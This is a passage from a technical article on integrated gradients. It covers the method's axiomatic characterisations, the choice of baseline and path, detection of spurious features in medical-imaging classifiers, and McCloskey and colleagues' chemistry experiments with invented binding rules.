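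(Lerma and Lucas also tighten the conditions for completeness. A continuous function with derivatives almost everywhere can still climb from 0 to 1 with a derivative of zero almost everywhere, as Cantor's staircase does, so the function's steepness must also be bounded.)

Economists studied the same mathematics before anyone applied it to neural networks. Suppose several departments of a firm order quantities $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ of a service, and $F(x)$ is the total bill. Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, which goes back to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), each department pays a price per unit equal to its average marginal cost as all orders grow in proportion from zero to their actual size. If we replace the bill with the model's score and the orders with the features, a department's total charge becomes a feature's integrated gradients attribution with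 a baseline of zero.

In *Paths and Consistency in Additive Cost Sharing*, Eric Friedman (2004) proved that a cost-sharing rule with no negative shares satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. On a monotone path, no feature reverses direction. The weights in the average may depend on the demands but not on the cost function. The theorem assumes that zero demand costs nothing, and that the cost function has continuous derivatives and never falls when a demand rises.

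Sundararajan and colleagues cited this theorem to support their claim that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy Implementation Invariance, Sensitivity (b), Linearity and Completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks, because a network's score can fall as a feature grows, ReLU can make the function non-differentiable at some points, and attributions can be negative.

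Their counterexample again uses $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then (1, 1), then (1, 0). The first leg doesn't change $F$ because $x_1$ is 0. On the second leg, $x_1$ rises to 1 while $x_2$ is 1, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1. On the third, $x_2$ falls back to 0 and gets −1. The attributions (1, −1) add up to the correct total of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But no average of monotone paths could produce these attributions, because $F$ never decreases as its inputs grow, so every monotone path gives attributions of zero or more.

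Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. For a fixed baseline and models with continuous derivatives, they proved that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, Sensitivity (b) and this axiom if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. They extended the result to ReLU networks, provided that almost all the paths in the average meet the kinks only at negligibly many points. In 2022 they left open whether any method satisfies the original four axioms without being an average of path methods, monotone or not.

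### All the credit or half of it

A method that averages attributions over several paths may still satisfy every axiom listed so far, including symmetry. The best-known example is the Shapley–Shubik method, the cost-sharing form of the Shapley value. It switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

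Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line between these points, the features are at $\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, so $x_1$ is always smaller. The gradient is therefore (1, 0) along the whole line, and integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a credit of 1 and $x_2$ a credit of 0.

Shapley–Shubik averages over the two orders in which the features can switch. If $x_1$ switches first, the features go to (1, 0), where the minimum is still 0, so the later switch of $x_2$ gets all the credit. If $x_2$ switches first, $x_1$ gets all the credit. Each feature therefore gets 1/2.

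Integrated gradients increases all features together, in proportion, from baseline to input. Along that path $x_1$ always limits the output and a little more $x_2$ would never help, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. Shapley–Shubik treats each feature as either fully absent or fully present and gives equal weight to every order of adding them. Neither feature has any effect alone, so they share the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

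Sundararajan, Taly and Yan have practical objections to Shapley–Shubik. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! orders, and evaluating one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients needs. The method also runs the network on mixtures of input and baseline that may look nothing like its training data, which they suspect could distort the attributions.

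The example also exposes a weakness of integrated gradients. With the input (1, 1.01), all the credit goes to $x_1$, and with (1.01, 1), it all goes to $x_2$. At exactly (1, 1), the line runs along the kink of the function, where the partial derivatives don't exist, so the attributions are undefined. Lundstrom and colleagues proved more generally that in models with ReLU or maximum functions, there may be no limit on how fast the attributions change relative to the input. There is such a limit if the gradient changes at a bounded rate.

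The Shapley value and integrated gradients also differ on products of powers. For $F = x_1^{100} x_2$ with a baseline of zero and both features at 2, the Shapley value splits the output equally, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, call the equal split naive and the integrated gradients split equitable. That judgement depends on counting how many times each feature appears as a factor. Someone who cared about what happens when a feature is missing would see no difference between the two features, because setting either to zero makes the output zero.

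### The uniqueness claim and its repair

To exclude methods like Shapley–Shubik, the 2017 paper considered only methods that use a single path. Its main theorem stated that integrated gradients is the only such method that preserves symmetry. The proof takes a path on which two features take different values and constructs a symmetric function that would give them unequal credit. This works for a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, because the two features start equal and end equal. But most inputs don't have equal features, and a method may choose a different path for each pair of endpoints, so the proof doesn't rule out other paths for those inputs.

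Lerma and Lucas proved what symmetry does force. If two features start at the same value and end at the same value, a smooth path on which every feature moves steadily in one direction must keep them equal throughout. In all other cases, symmetry does not restrict the path. They gave a counterexample to the theorem, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later gave a simpler one. For two features between 0 and 1, let

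$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\, t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}.$$

If both features change by the same amount, the exponents are equal and the path is straight, so the method preserves symmetry. If the changes differ, the path bends. Take $F = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2). The path is then $(t, \tfrac{1}{2} t^{1/4})$, and the attributions are

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 \tfrac{1}{2} t^{1/4} \, dt = 0.4, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 t \cdot \tfrac{1}{8} t^{-3/4} \, dt = 0.1.$$

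Integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each. Both methods are path methods, both preserve symmetry, and they disagree.

Lerma and Lucas called their own counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up straight-line paths because of it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) provides a less artificial one, a path whose direction depends on the gradients at each point. The paper offers a proof that this path also preserves symmetry, essentially because two symmetric features with equal values have equal gradients and therefore change together.

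Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap with *affine scale invariance*, the axiom that changing a feature's units must not change its attribution. If developers convert a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius in the input and the baseline, and adjust the model to match, the attribution should stay the same. Under their corrected theorem, integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, on all models for which integrated gradients is defined.

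The proof first rescales the features so that the baseline becomes all zeros and the input all ones, which is possible for any baseline and input that differ in every feature. All the features then start equal and end equal, so symmetry forces them to move together along the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from the original baseline to the original input. The curved path above fails the new axiom because its exponent depends on the size of the change, and therefore on the units.

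This is one of four characterisations in the paper:

| Methods considered | Properties that only integrated gradients has |
|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, Sensitivity (b), non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
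| All methods with a baseline, on models that equal their Taylor series | The split of powers shown above (100/101 and 1/101), continuity under Taylor approximation |

*Proportionality* requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this seems more natural for investors sharing a payout than for features of a network. *Symmetric monotonicity* requires that if one feature's gradient is nowhere larger than another's, its attribution per unit of change is not larger either.

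The correction has been slow to spread. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2026 survey, lists the 2023 characterisations but still credits the 2017 axioms with uniquely determining the straight-line path. It also describes Guided Integrated Gradients as losing symmetry.

### What the axioms leave open

All these theorems take the baseline as given. For $F = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature an attribution of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature doesn't change, so the second gets the full attribution of 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses this example to argue that both answers are valid but belong to different comparisons. The choice of axioms is also open. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and note that in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property.

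The axioms are also rules for dividing a cost fairly, which is the problem they came from. When departments split a bill, the shares determine what each one pays. A developer who suspects a shortcut wants to measure how much the model relies on a feature, and the shares can mislead her about that. Suppose the score is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1 = 1$ measures the lungs and $x_2 = 3$ the tag. Integrated gradients gives the tag no credit, yet removing the tag ($x_2 = 0$) lowers the score from 1 to 0. In the earlier model $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - c - 2s)$, the tag $s$ got 2/3 of the credit, yet removing it leaves the score at 1, because the clouded lungs $c$ are enough by themselves.

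## How much do the baseline and the path change the answer?

Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input. This is harmless as long as the baseline value carries no information, but a classifier can rely on the absence of something.

### When the cue is a missing marker

Suppose a hospital marks the scans of healthy patients, and a network has learned to treat a missing marker as a sign of pneumonia. With $c$ for clouded lungs and $s$ for the marker, let

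$$G(c, s) = 0.3c + 0.7(1 - s).$$

A scan with clouded lungs and no marker is the input (1, 0), which the model scores as 1. The obvious baseline is a black image with neither feature, (0, 0). The alternative is a scan with clear lungs and a marker, (0, 1).

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | $\text{IG}_c$ | $\text{IG}_s$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), black image | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
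| (0, 1), healthy and marked | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Both rows are correct. The first explains why the scan scores higher than a black image, and the second explains why it scores higher than a healthy patient's scan. The baseline determines which comparison the attributions explain, and only the second comparison reveals the shortcut.

In this case, checking that the baseline scores near zero would have revealed the problem, because the black image already scores 0.7. But the check doesn't always help. Suppose the network predicts pneumonia only if it finds clouded lungs *and* no marker, so that $H = c(1 - s)$. The black image now scores 0 and passes the check. For an image with clouded lungs and no marker, integrated gradients then gives $c$ the full 1 and $s$ nothing, although adding the marker would take the score from 1 to 0. With the baseline (0, 1), which also scores 0, each feature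 gets 1/2.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out that a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but gets no credit for a prediction of high risk when the baseline is all zeros. They also found that a black baseline left the black parts of a killer whale out of the attribution map. A baseline is meant to give missing features no credit, but a black pixel can mean either that nothing is there or that something dark is. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for skin cancer images because black is strongly associated with melanoma.

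### What the usual baselines assume

A near-zero score isn't enough to make a baseline neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that one could take a picture of a microscope and alter it slightly until a network's score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions relative to that picture could include artifacts of the alteration. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) traces the difficulty to the idea of a "missing" feature, which has no agreed quantitative measure. Each common baseline makes its own assumption about it:

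| Baseline | Assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Black pixels carry no signal | Dark features get little or no credit |
| Farthest image (each pixel black or white, whichever is farther from its actual value) | Every pixel should differ from the baseline | The baseline contains a lot of information about the original |
| Blurred copy of the input | Losing detail means losing information | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get too little credit |
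| Random noise | No pixel value is special | Some pixels match the baseline by chance |
| Mean of the data | An average value is neutral | Features with average values get no credit |
| Zero embedding, for text | Unimportant words have embeddings near zero | The zero embedding usually belongs to no word |
| Padding tokens, for text | Filler carries no meaning | A text made only of filler is unlike the training texts |

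Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero embedding by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Neither text baseline can reveal reliance on a missing word, because a missing word has no position in the text and so gets no attribution. To detect that reliance, a developer would need a reference text that contains the word.

For some networks, integrating along the path is unnecessary when the baseline is zero. These are networks where scaling the input by any positive factor scales the output by the same factor, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. In these networks, the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, so integrated gradients equals gradient times input, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes.

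A neutral baseline is even harder to find when a network predicts a quantity, such as temperature, because there is no class that means "nothing here". Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast a simple chaotic system with known equations, so they could calculate what different attribution methods should return. They found that methods with a user-chosen baseline measure something different from methods with a built-in reference point, so disagreement between the two doesn't show that either is wrong. Another option, possible for molecules, is to train the network to treat a chosen baseline as neutral.

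No baseline is clearly best. Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the pixels that each baseline ranked highest, and measured how far the network's score for the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. Any such test must define what counts as a missing pixel, and it may favour the baseline that uses the same definition.

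### Averaging over real examples

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing a single baseline. Their method, *expected gradients*, averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data distribution $D$:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x_i') \, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right].$$

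Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training data. To estimate this average, software draws a training example $x'$ and a random fraction $\alpha$, computes the gradient at the point that fraction of the way from $x'$ to the input, and multiplies it by the difference between the input and $x'$. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Each draw needs one gradient, whereas computing the full integral would take dozens for each baseline. The attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the data. Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, where they penalised unwanted attributions, and one draw per example was enough for that.

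Expected gradients can detect the missing marker in $G$, but the amount of credit depends on how common the marker is among the reference scans. Each marked reference scan contributes 0.7 and each unmarked one contributes 0. For the same network, $s$ gets 0.35 if half the reference scans carry the marker and 0.035 if 5% do. A developer can make the comparison more specific by drawing references only from healthy patients. If 95% of those scans carry the marker, $s$ gets 0.665.

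Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark measures with synthetic data, typically by about 2%. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$, but their test counts wins as if the 18 measures were independent. The measures use the same data and overlap in what they test, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) found that expected gradients often gives too much credit to irrelevant background, which is a serious drawback when the background is the suspected shortcut.

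Sturmfels and colleagues tested expected gradients on a planted spurious feature. They altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images scored above 99%. Expected gradients, with the training data as references, highlighted the corner, and removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced a map of the digits' outlines that looked more sensible than the expected gradients map. The cue for 0 is a black corner, so integrated gradients with a black baseline would have to give that corner zero attribution.

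### Images that resemble nothing in the training data

The midpoint of the line from a black image to a radiograph is the radiograph at half brightness, and the midpoint between two patients' radiographs is an overlay of the two. The network may never have trained on images like these, so nothing in training ensures that its gradients there are meaningful. Changing the baseline doesn't necessarily help. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that black images and random noise are both outliers for most trained networks, so averaging over many noise baselines doesn't solve the problem.

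*Guided Integrated Gradients* explains how noise like that found by Miglani and colleagues on the flat part of the path gets into the attributions. The change in score along the line depends only on the part of the gradient that points along it. The contributions from the rest of the gradient sum to zero across the pixels at each step, so they don't affect completeness, but they do change the attributions of individual pixels. Often these contributions don't cancel over the path, because gradients at different points on it tend to be correlated.

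### The order in which features arrive

Several alternatives to the straight-line path keep the endpoints but change the order in which features reach their final values. In the earlier model $F = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - c - 2s)$, the straight line gives the lungs 1/3 of the credit and the tag 2/3. Raising $c$ first gives all the credit to the lungs, and raising $s$ first gives it all to the tag. If a network uses only the tag, every path gives the tag the whole change in score. The path therefore matters most when the network combines a shortcut with core features.

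Guided IG tries to avoid regions with large gradients. Its algorithm works as follows:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the input.
4. Add each pixel's gradient times its movement to its attribution.
5. Recompute the gradient and repeat from step 2 until the image matches the input.

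(The 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the rule the wrong way round, as following the steepest derivative.)

In the two-feature model, Guided IG attributes 1 to the lungs and 0 to the tag, because the network is more sensitive to the tag. The gradient at (0, 0) is (1, 2), so the method changes the lungs first, and the score reaches 1 before the tag has changed. An optional setting makes the path return to the straight line at chosen points, which the paper calls anchors. With one anchor, at the midpoint, each feature gets 1/2, and with more anchors the split approaches 1/3 and 2/3 again. A toy model can't show how often trained networks behave like this, but a developer looking for shortcuts should be wary of a method that introduces the most influential pixels last.

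Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. In the limit of infinite blur, every pixel takes the image's average value. The intermediate images look more natural than dimmed ones, but small details such as a tag appear late. If the score has already levelled off by then, these details get little credit.

Manifold methods use a generative model, a second network trained to produce realistic images, and route the path through images that it can produce. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes one such method, Latent Integrated Gradients, which builds on a medical-imaging system called MedXGAN. The system edits the scan until the classifier's score is near zero and uses the result as the baseline. It then interpolates between the baseline and the original scan in the generative model's internal representation. The published formula multiplies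 the average gradient by the pixel's total change, which doesn't guarantee completeness on a curved path. For $F = x_1 x_2$ and the path $(t, t^2)$ from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, the attributions would be 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6 instead of 1. The generative model also needs checking, because if its training data always pairs the tag with the illness, it may be unable to produce an image with only one of them.

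Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, need no second network. They use singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between input and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength $\sigma_i$. The strongest usually capture broad structure and the weakest capture fine detail and noise. With the paper's usual setting, pattern $i$ begins to appear at

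$$\alpha = 0.6\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

and is complete 0.4 later. The strongest pattern therefore arrives over the first 40% of the path and the weakest over the last 40%. A white tag of 10 by 20 pixels on an evenly grey image of 224 by 224 would have less than a tenth of the strength of the leading pattern, so it would start to stand out only after the halfway point. As with Blur IG, that could be too late to earn any credit.

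Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better scores than other path methods on several image datasets. They caution that their path is optimal only in how well it approximates the image at each stage, which doesn't make the attributions faithful to the network.

### Reweighting the steps

Two other proposals from 2026 can keep the straight line and change how much each step counts. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average integrated gradients over baselines placed along the line itself. They prove that, with evenly spread baselines, this is the same as weighting the gradient at each point by $\alpha$:

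$$\text{PS-IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \alpha \, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

A weighted version of integrated gradients multiplies the gradient at step $k$ of $m$ by $k/m$ before averaging. This reportedly reduces the variance to one third. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed the reduction on three functions of three variables by adding random noise to the gradients in 1,000 trials.

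The weighting also shrinks the signal, so the gain is less impressive than it sounds. If the gradient is constant, the attribution halves while the typical size of the noise falls only by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, so the signal-to-noise ratio gets slightly worse. Saturation makes it much worse, because the method gives the greatest weight to the end of the path, where the score no longer changes. In the model $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - c - 2s)$, the attributions to the lungs and the tag fall from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/18 and 1/9. The tag's is still twice as large, but both are six times smaller. They add up to 1/6 because the method doesn't satisfy ordinary completeness, and its attributions instead account for the difference from the average score along the path. The experiment measured only variance and numerical error, and had no spurious feature to detect.

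Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, replace the gradient with a weight. At each step they measure how much the score changed, then divide that change among the features in proportion to

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$. A small $\tau$ concentrates the credit on the features with the largest gradients, and a large $\tau$ spreads it almost evenly. The attributions are the sums of these shares over all steps. Myana and colleagues found that $\tau = 3$ worked for several networks.

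The new formula has no factor $x_i - x_i'$, so a black baseline no longer hides the missing marker in $G$. With $\tau = 3$, the rise of 0.3 splits into 0.14 for the lungs and 0.16 for the marker. Suppose there is also a third feature that the network ignores. Its gradient is zero, so its weight is proportional to $e^0 = 1$, and the split becomes about 0.10, 0.11 and 0.09. The ignored feature gets nearly as much credit as the other two, which violates Sensitivity (b) and could cause a false alarm. A smaller $\tau$ would widen the gap between the ignored feature and the other two, but no value of $\tau$ makes the ignored feature's attribution exactly zero.

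Across eleven image networks, Myana and colleagues report an improvement over the next-best method of about 24% in localization and about 47-fold in stability. They assessed four properties:

- **Fidelity** measures how the network's confidence or accuracy changes as pixels are added or removed in order of attribution. The average gain here was only 0.44%.
- **Localization** measures how well the map coincides with the object in the picture.
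- **Stability** measures how little the map changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Noise** measures how grainy the map is.

None of these tests checks whether a map finds a known spurious feature, and two of them could give a good score to a map that misses it. If a network relies on the background, a correct map highlights pixels outside the object and scores poorly on localization. A map that gave every pixel the same attribution would be very stable but wouldn't show which features the network relies on.

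The older alternatives did not reliably improve on plain integrated gradients in the same 2026 fidelity tests, which used three measures on each of six networks. Guided IG did worse in 16 of the 18 comparisons, although the Guided IG paper had reported better results than other methods in nearly every experiment. Blur IG did better in nine and worse in nine.

### What a report should state

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images, yet Myana and colleagues used a black one and described it as standard practice. The survey accepts that attributions depend on the baseline, and objects only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the resulting attribution as the only correct one. Its checklist, published in July 2026, has ten items, illustrated here with the survey's own example of integrated gradients on an image classifier:

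| What to state | The survey's example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output explained | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; logit of the predicted class |
| 2. What counts as a feature, and how the map is displayed | Single pixels |
| 3. Baseline or set of baselines | Blurred copy of the input (blur width 30 pixels) |
| 4. What replaces an absent feature | Its value in the baseline |
| 5. Path and number of steps | Straight line, 200 steps |
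| 6. Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Both sensitivity axioms, implementation invariance, completeness, linearity, symmetry |
| 7. Numerical error and any randomness | Error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps |
| 8. Whether the map changes when the weights are randomised | Yes |
| 9. A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Insertion score 0.74; sensitivity 0.18 to changes within a radius of 0.02 |
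| 10. Known failures that may apply | Saturated gradients; blends unlike the training images |

The survey's two authors proposed the checklist, and it is not an agreed standard. Its third item is especially useful when searching for spurious features, because a reader who knows that the baseline was black also knows that a black region could not have been highlighted.

But a study could complete all ten items and still fail to detect that a model relies on the marker's absence. Where the marker is absent, the scan shows an even background, which looks the same when blurred. The difference from the blurred baseline is then close to zero, so the spot gets almost no attribution. To find this shortcut, a developer would have to add a baseline that contains the marker, such as the scan of a healthy patient, and report the two sets of attributions side by side.

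## How did attributions expose spurious features in chemistry models with near-perfect accuracy?

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues used attributions to find a defect in a network for virtual screening, which predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, which a chemist would expect to matter. The network's architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so any two atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically.

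The developers could confirm that flaw by looking at the design. A shortcut learned from data is harder to confirm, because nobody knows which rule the network has learned, and in drug discovery chemists often don't know the correct rule either. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, removed the second uncertainty by inventing the rules themselves. (Ankur Taly had also co-invented integrated gradients.)

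### Sixteen invented rules

McCloskey and colleagues took real molecules from ZINC, a public database of compounds, and labeled a molecule as "binding" if it satisfied a rule about its functional groups (small, common arrangements of atoms). They built 16 rules from ten groups, each combining up to four groups with "and", "or" and "no". One rule requires only a phenyl, a ring of six carbon atoms. Another requires a primary amine (a nitrogen with two hydrogens), an ether (an oxygen between two carbons) and a phenyl. The labels contained no measurement errors because a computer program assigned them.

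A model could use one chemical group as a proxy for another if the two often occurred together, so the experimenters balanced the data. A rule with three groups allows eight combinations of present and absent, and they sampled 1,200 molecules for each, keeping about a tenth for testing. Molecules with an amine and an ether but no phenyl were therefore as common as molecules with all three. However, other structures in the molecules could still correlate with the label, because the experimenters balanced only the groups named in the rule.

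For each rule, they trained two published types of network, a graph convolution network (the "graph network" below) and a message-passing network. Both represent a molecule by features of its atoms and pairs of atoms.

### A baseline trained to be neutral

The baseline was an empty molecule, with every atom and pair feature set to zero. A network would not necessarily give this input a neutral score, so McCloskey and colleagues trained theirs to do so. According to their preprint, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), each training batch of 99 examples held 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the empty molecule labeled as binding and 33 copies labeled as not binding. Because the copies have identical features, the network minimizes its error on them by scoring the empty molecule 0.5.

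By completeness, the attributions then add up to the molecule's score minus 0.5. The atoms' attributions sum to 0.47 for a molecule that scores 0.97 and to −0.48 for one that scores 0.02. Because the baseline has to be trained in this way, a developer can't apply the method to a finished network without training it further.

They approximated the integral with 90 steps. The result includes attributions for pairs of atoms as well as single atoms. They split each pair's attribution equally between its two atoms, which preserves the total.

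### Scoring the attributions against the rule

If the network has learned the rule, the atoms in the rule's groups should get the highest attributions. *Attribution-AUC* measures this for one molecule as the probability that a random atom from those groups has a higher attribution than a random one from the rest of the molecule. As with a classifier's AUC, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

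For one molecule under the phenyl rule, the six ring atoms had attributions of 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07. The highest attribution outside the ring was 0.03, so the attribution-AUC was 1. If the molecule had ten atoms outside the ring and one of them had an attribution of 0.10, that atom would outrank three of the ring atoms. Then 57 of the 60 pairs of a ring atom and a non-ring atom would be in the right order, and the attribution-AUC would be 0.95. The measure depends only on this order, so it doesn't reflect how unevenly attribution is spread across the ring atoms.

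If a rule forbids a group, that group's atoms should have the lowest attributions, so the calculation reverses all the signs first. If a rule requires some groups and forbids others, the molecule's attribution-AUC is the average of the two results. A molecule can satisfy some rules in several ways. If the rule is "a phenyl or an alkyne", a network may use either group, and a molecule may contain two phenyls when one is enough. In these cases the calculation tries every correct choice of atoms and keeps the highest value.

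On held-out molecules, the model AUC was at least 0.99 for every rule with the graph network and for all but two with the message-passing network. The attribution-AUC varied much more. The graph network had a model AUC of 0.995 on both the phenyl rule and the "primary amine and ether and phenyl" rule, but its attribution-AUC was 0.98 on the first and 0.70 on the second. Attribution-AUC generally fell as the rules grew more complicated.

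Part of this decline may come from the measure. McCloskey and colleagues averaged over all held-out molecules, including those that don't bind. Under the sampling they describe, only one in eight molecules satisfies a rule that requires three groups. If a molecule has the required amine and ether but lacks the required phenyl, a perfect network would score it near 0 because the phenyl is missing, but the missing ring has no atoms to receive attribution. The total attribution of −0.5 has to go to atoms that are present, and the amine and the ether may not rank highest among them. Rules that require a single group avoid this problem, because a molecule without the group has none of the rule's atoms to rank.

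### Is the attribution wrong, or the model?

A low attribution-AUC may mean either that the network learned something other than the rule, or that it learned the rule but integrated gradients misattributed its predictions. Test-set scores don't distinguish these cases because they are nearly perfect in both.

McCloskey and colleagues therefore looked for correctly classified molecules with high attributions on atoms that the rule doesn't mention, and edited those atoms while making sure that the rule still held. A network that followed the rule would classify the edited molecules the same way.

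The graph network gave a binding score of 0.97 to a molecule with a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl. Several atoms in other rings had unexpectedly high attributions. When the experimenters altered those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine, the score fell to 0.20, although the molecule still had all three groups. For a different rule, another molecule scored 0.97, with a misplaced attribution on the carbon of a carbonyl (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). When they replaced the double bond with a single bond, the score fell to 0.018.

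They found at least one successful edit for every rule without a high attribution-AUC, and concluded that the networks had not learned those rules. That conclusion is hard to avoid, at least for the molecules above, because the rule is known and the network misclassifies them. They also concluded that the attributions were faithful to the network, but the evidence for this is weaker.

The carbonyl edit doesn't necessarily show that the network relied on the carbonyl, because the edit may also have added an alcohol. The rule the network was supposed to learn requires a fluoride, an unbranched alkane (a simple carbon chain), and either a primary amine or no alcohol. Turning a carbonyl's double bond into a single one normally gives the oxygen a hydrogen, and the study counts any such oxygen as an alcohol. If that happened here, the molecule still satisfied the rule only because it contained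 a primary amine. The network may have reacted to the new alcohol and failed to account for the amine, which would still be a failure to learn the rule.

### How common are the failures?

The experimenters chose these edits by hand after inspecting a few molecules, so the edits show that failures exist but not how often they occur. The study also reports no comparison with equally small edits to atoms with low attributions, which makes it hard to say how much the attributions helped.

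A second test set, Zinc+2, gives some idea of the frequency. A program started from the held-out molecules and added or removed an atom or a bond in nearly every way that the chemical rules of bonding allow, then did the same to the results. This produced about 5,000 times as many molecules. McCloskey and colleagues report the following values for a selection of rules:

| Rule | Network | Model AUC, held-out | Model AUC, Zinc+2 | Attribution-AUC |
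|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene (two fused rings) | Graph | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| No primary amine | Message-passing | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.00 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | Message-passing | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | Graph | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.70 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | Message-passing | 0.990 | 0.915 | 0.60 |
| Unbranched alkane, primary amine and carbonyl, no ether | Message-passing | 0.980 | 0.812 | 0.62 |

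The graph network's AUC fell only from 0.995 to 0.992 for the rule behind the first edited molecule, so mistakes like the one at 0.20 must be rare among small edits. McCloskey and colleagues accept that such mistakes can be rare, but argue that misplaced attributions make them easy to find.

The table also shows that attribution-AUC does not reliably predict how well a network handles edited molecules. The message-passing network had one of the lowest attribution-AUCs in the study for "fluoride and carbonyl" but lost almost nothing on Zinc+2, while for "no primary amine" it had a perfect attribution-AUC and lost more than five points. Still, testing on Zinc+2 revealed differences between the two types of network that the held-out test missed. Their held-out scores were similar on 15 of the 16 rules, but on the last rule in the table, the graph network scored 0.975 on Zinc+2 and the message-passing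 network scored 0.812.

### An invented rule for a real protein

Chemists who work on a real protein usually have a hypothesis about how molecules bind to it. McCloskey and colleagues propose a way to check whether a network could learn that hypothesis from the available data:

1. Write the hypothesis as a rule about functional groups.
2. Relabel the molecules in the dataset according to the rule.
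3. Train a network on the new labels.
4. Compute its attributions and compare them with the rule.

If the attributions miss the rule, they recommend a simpler or more strongly regularised network, or more varied data.

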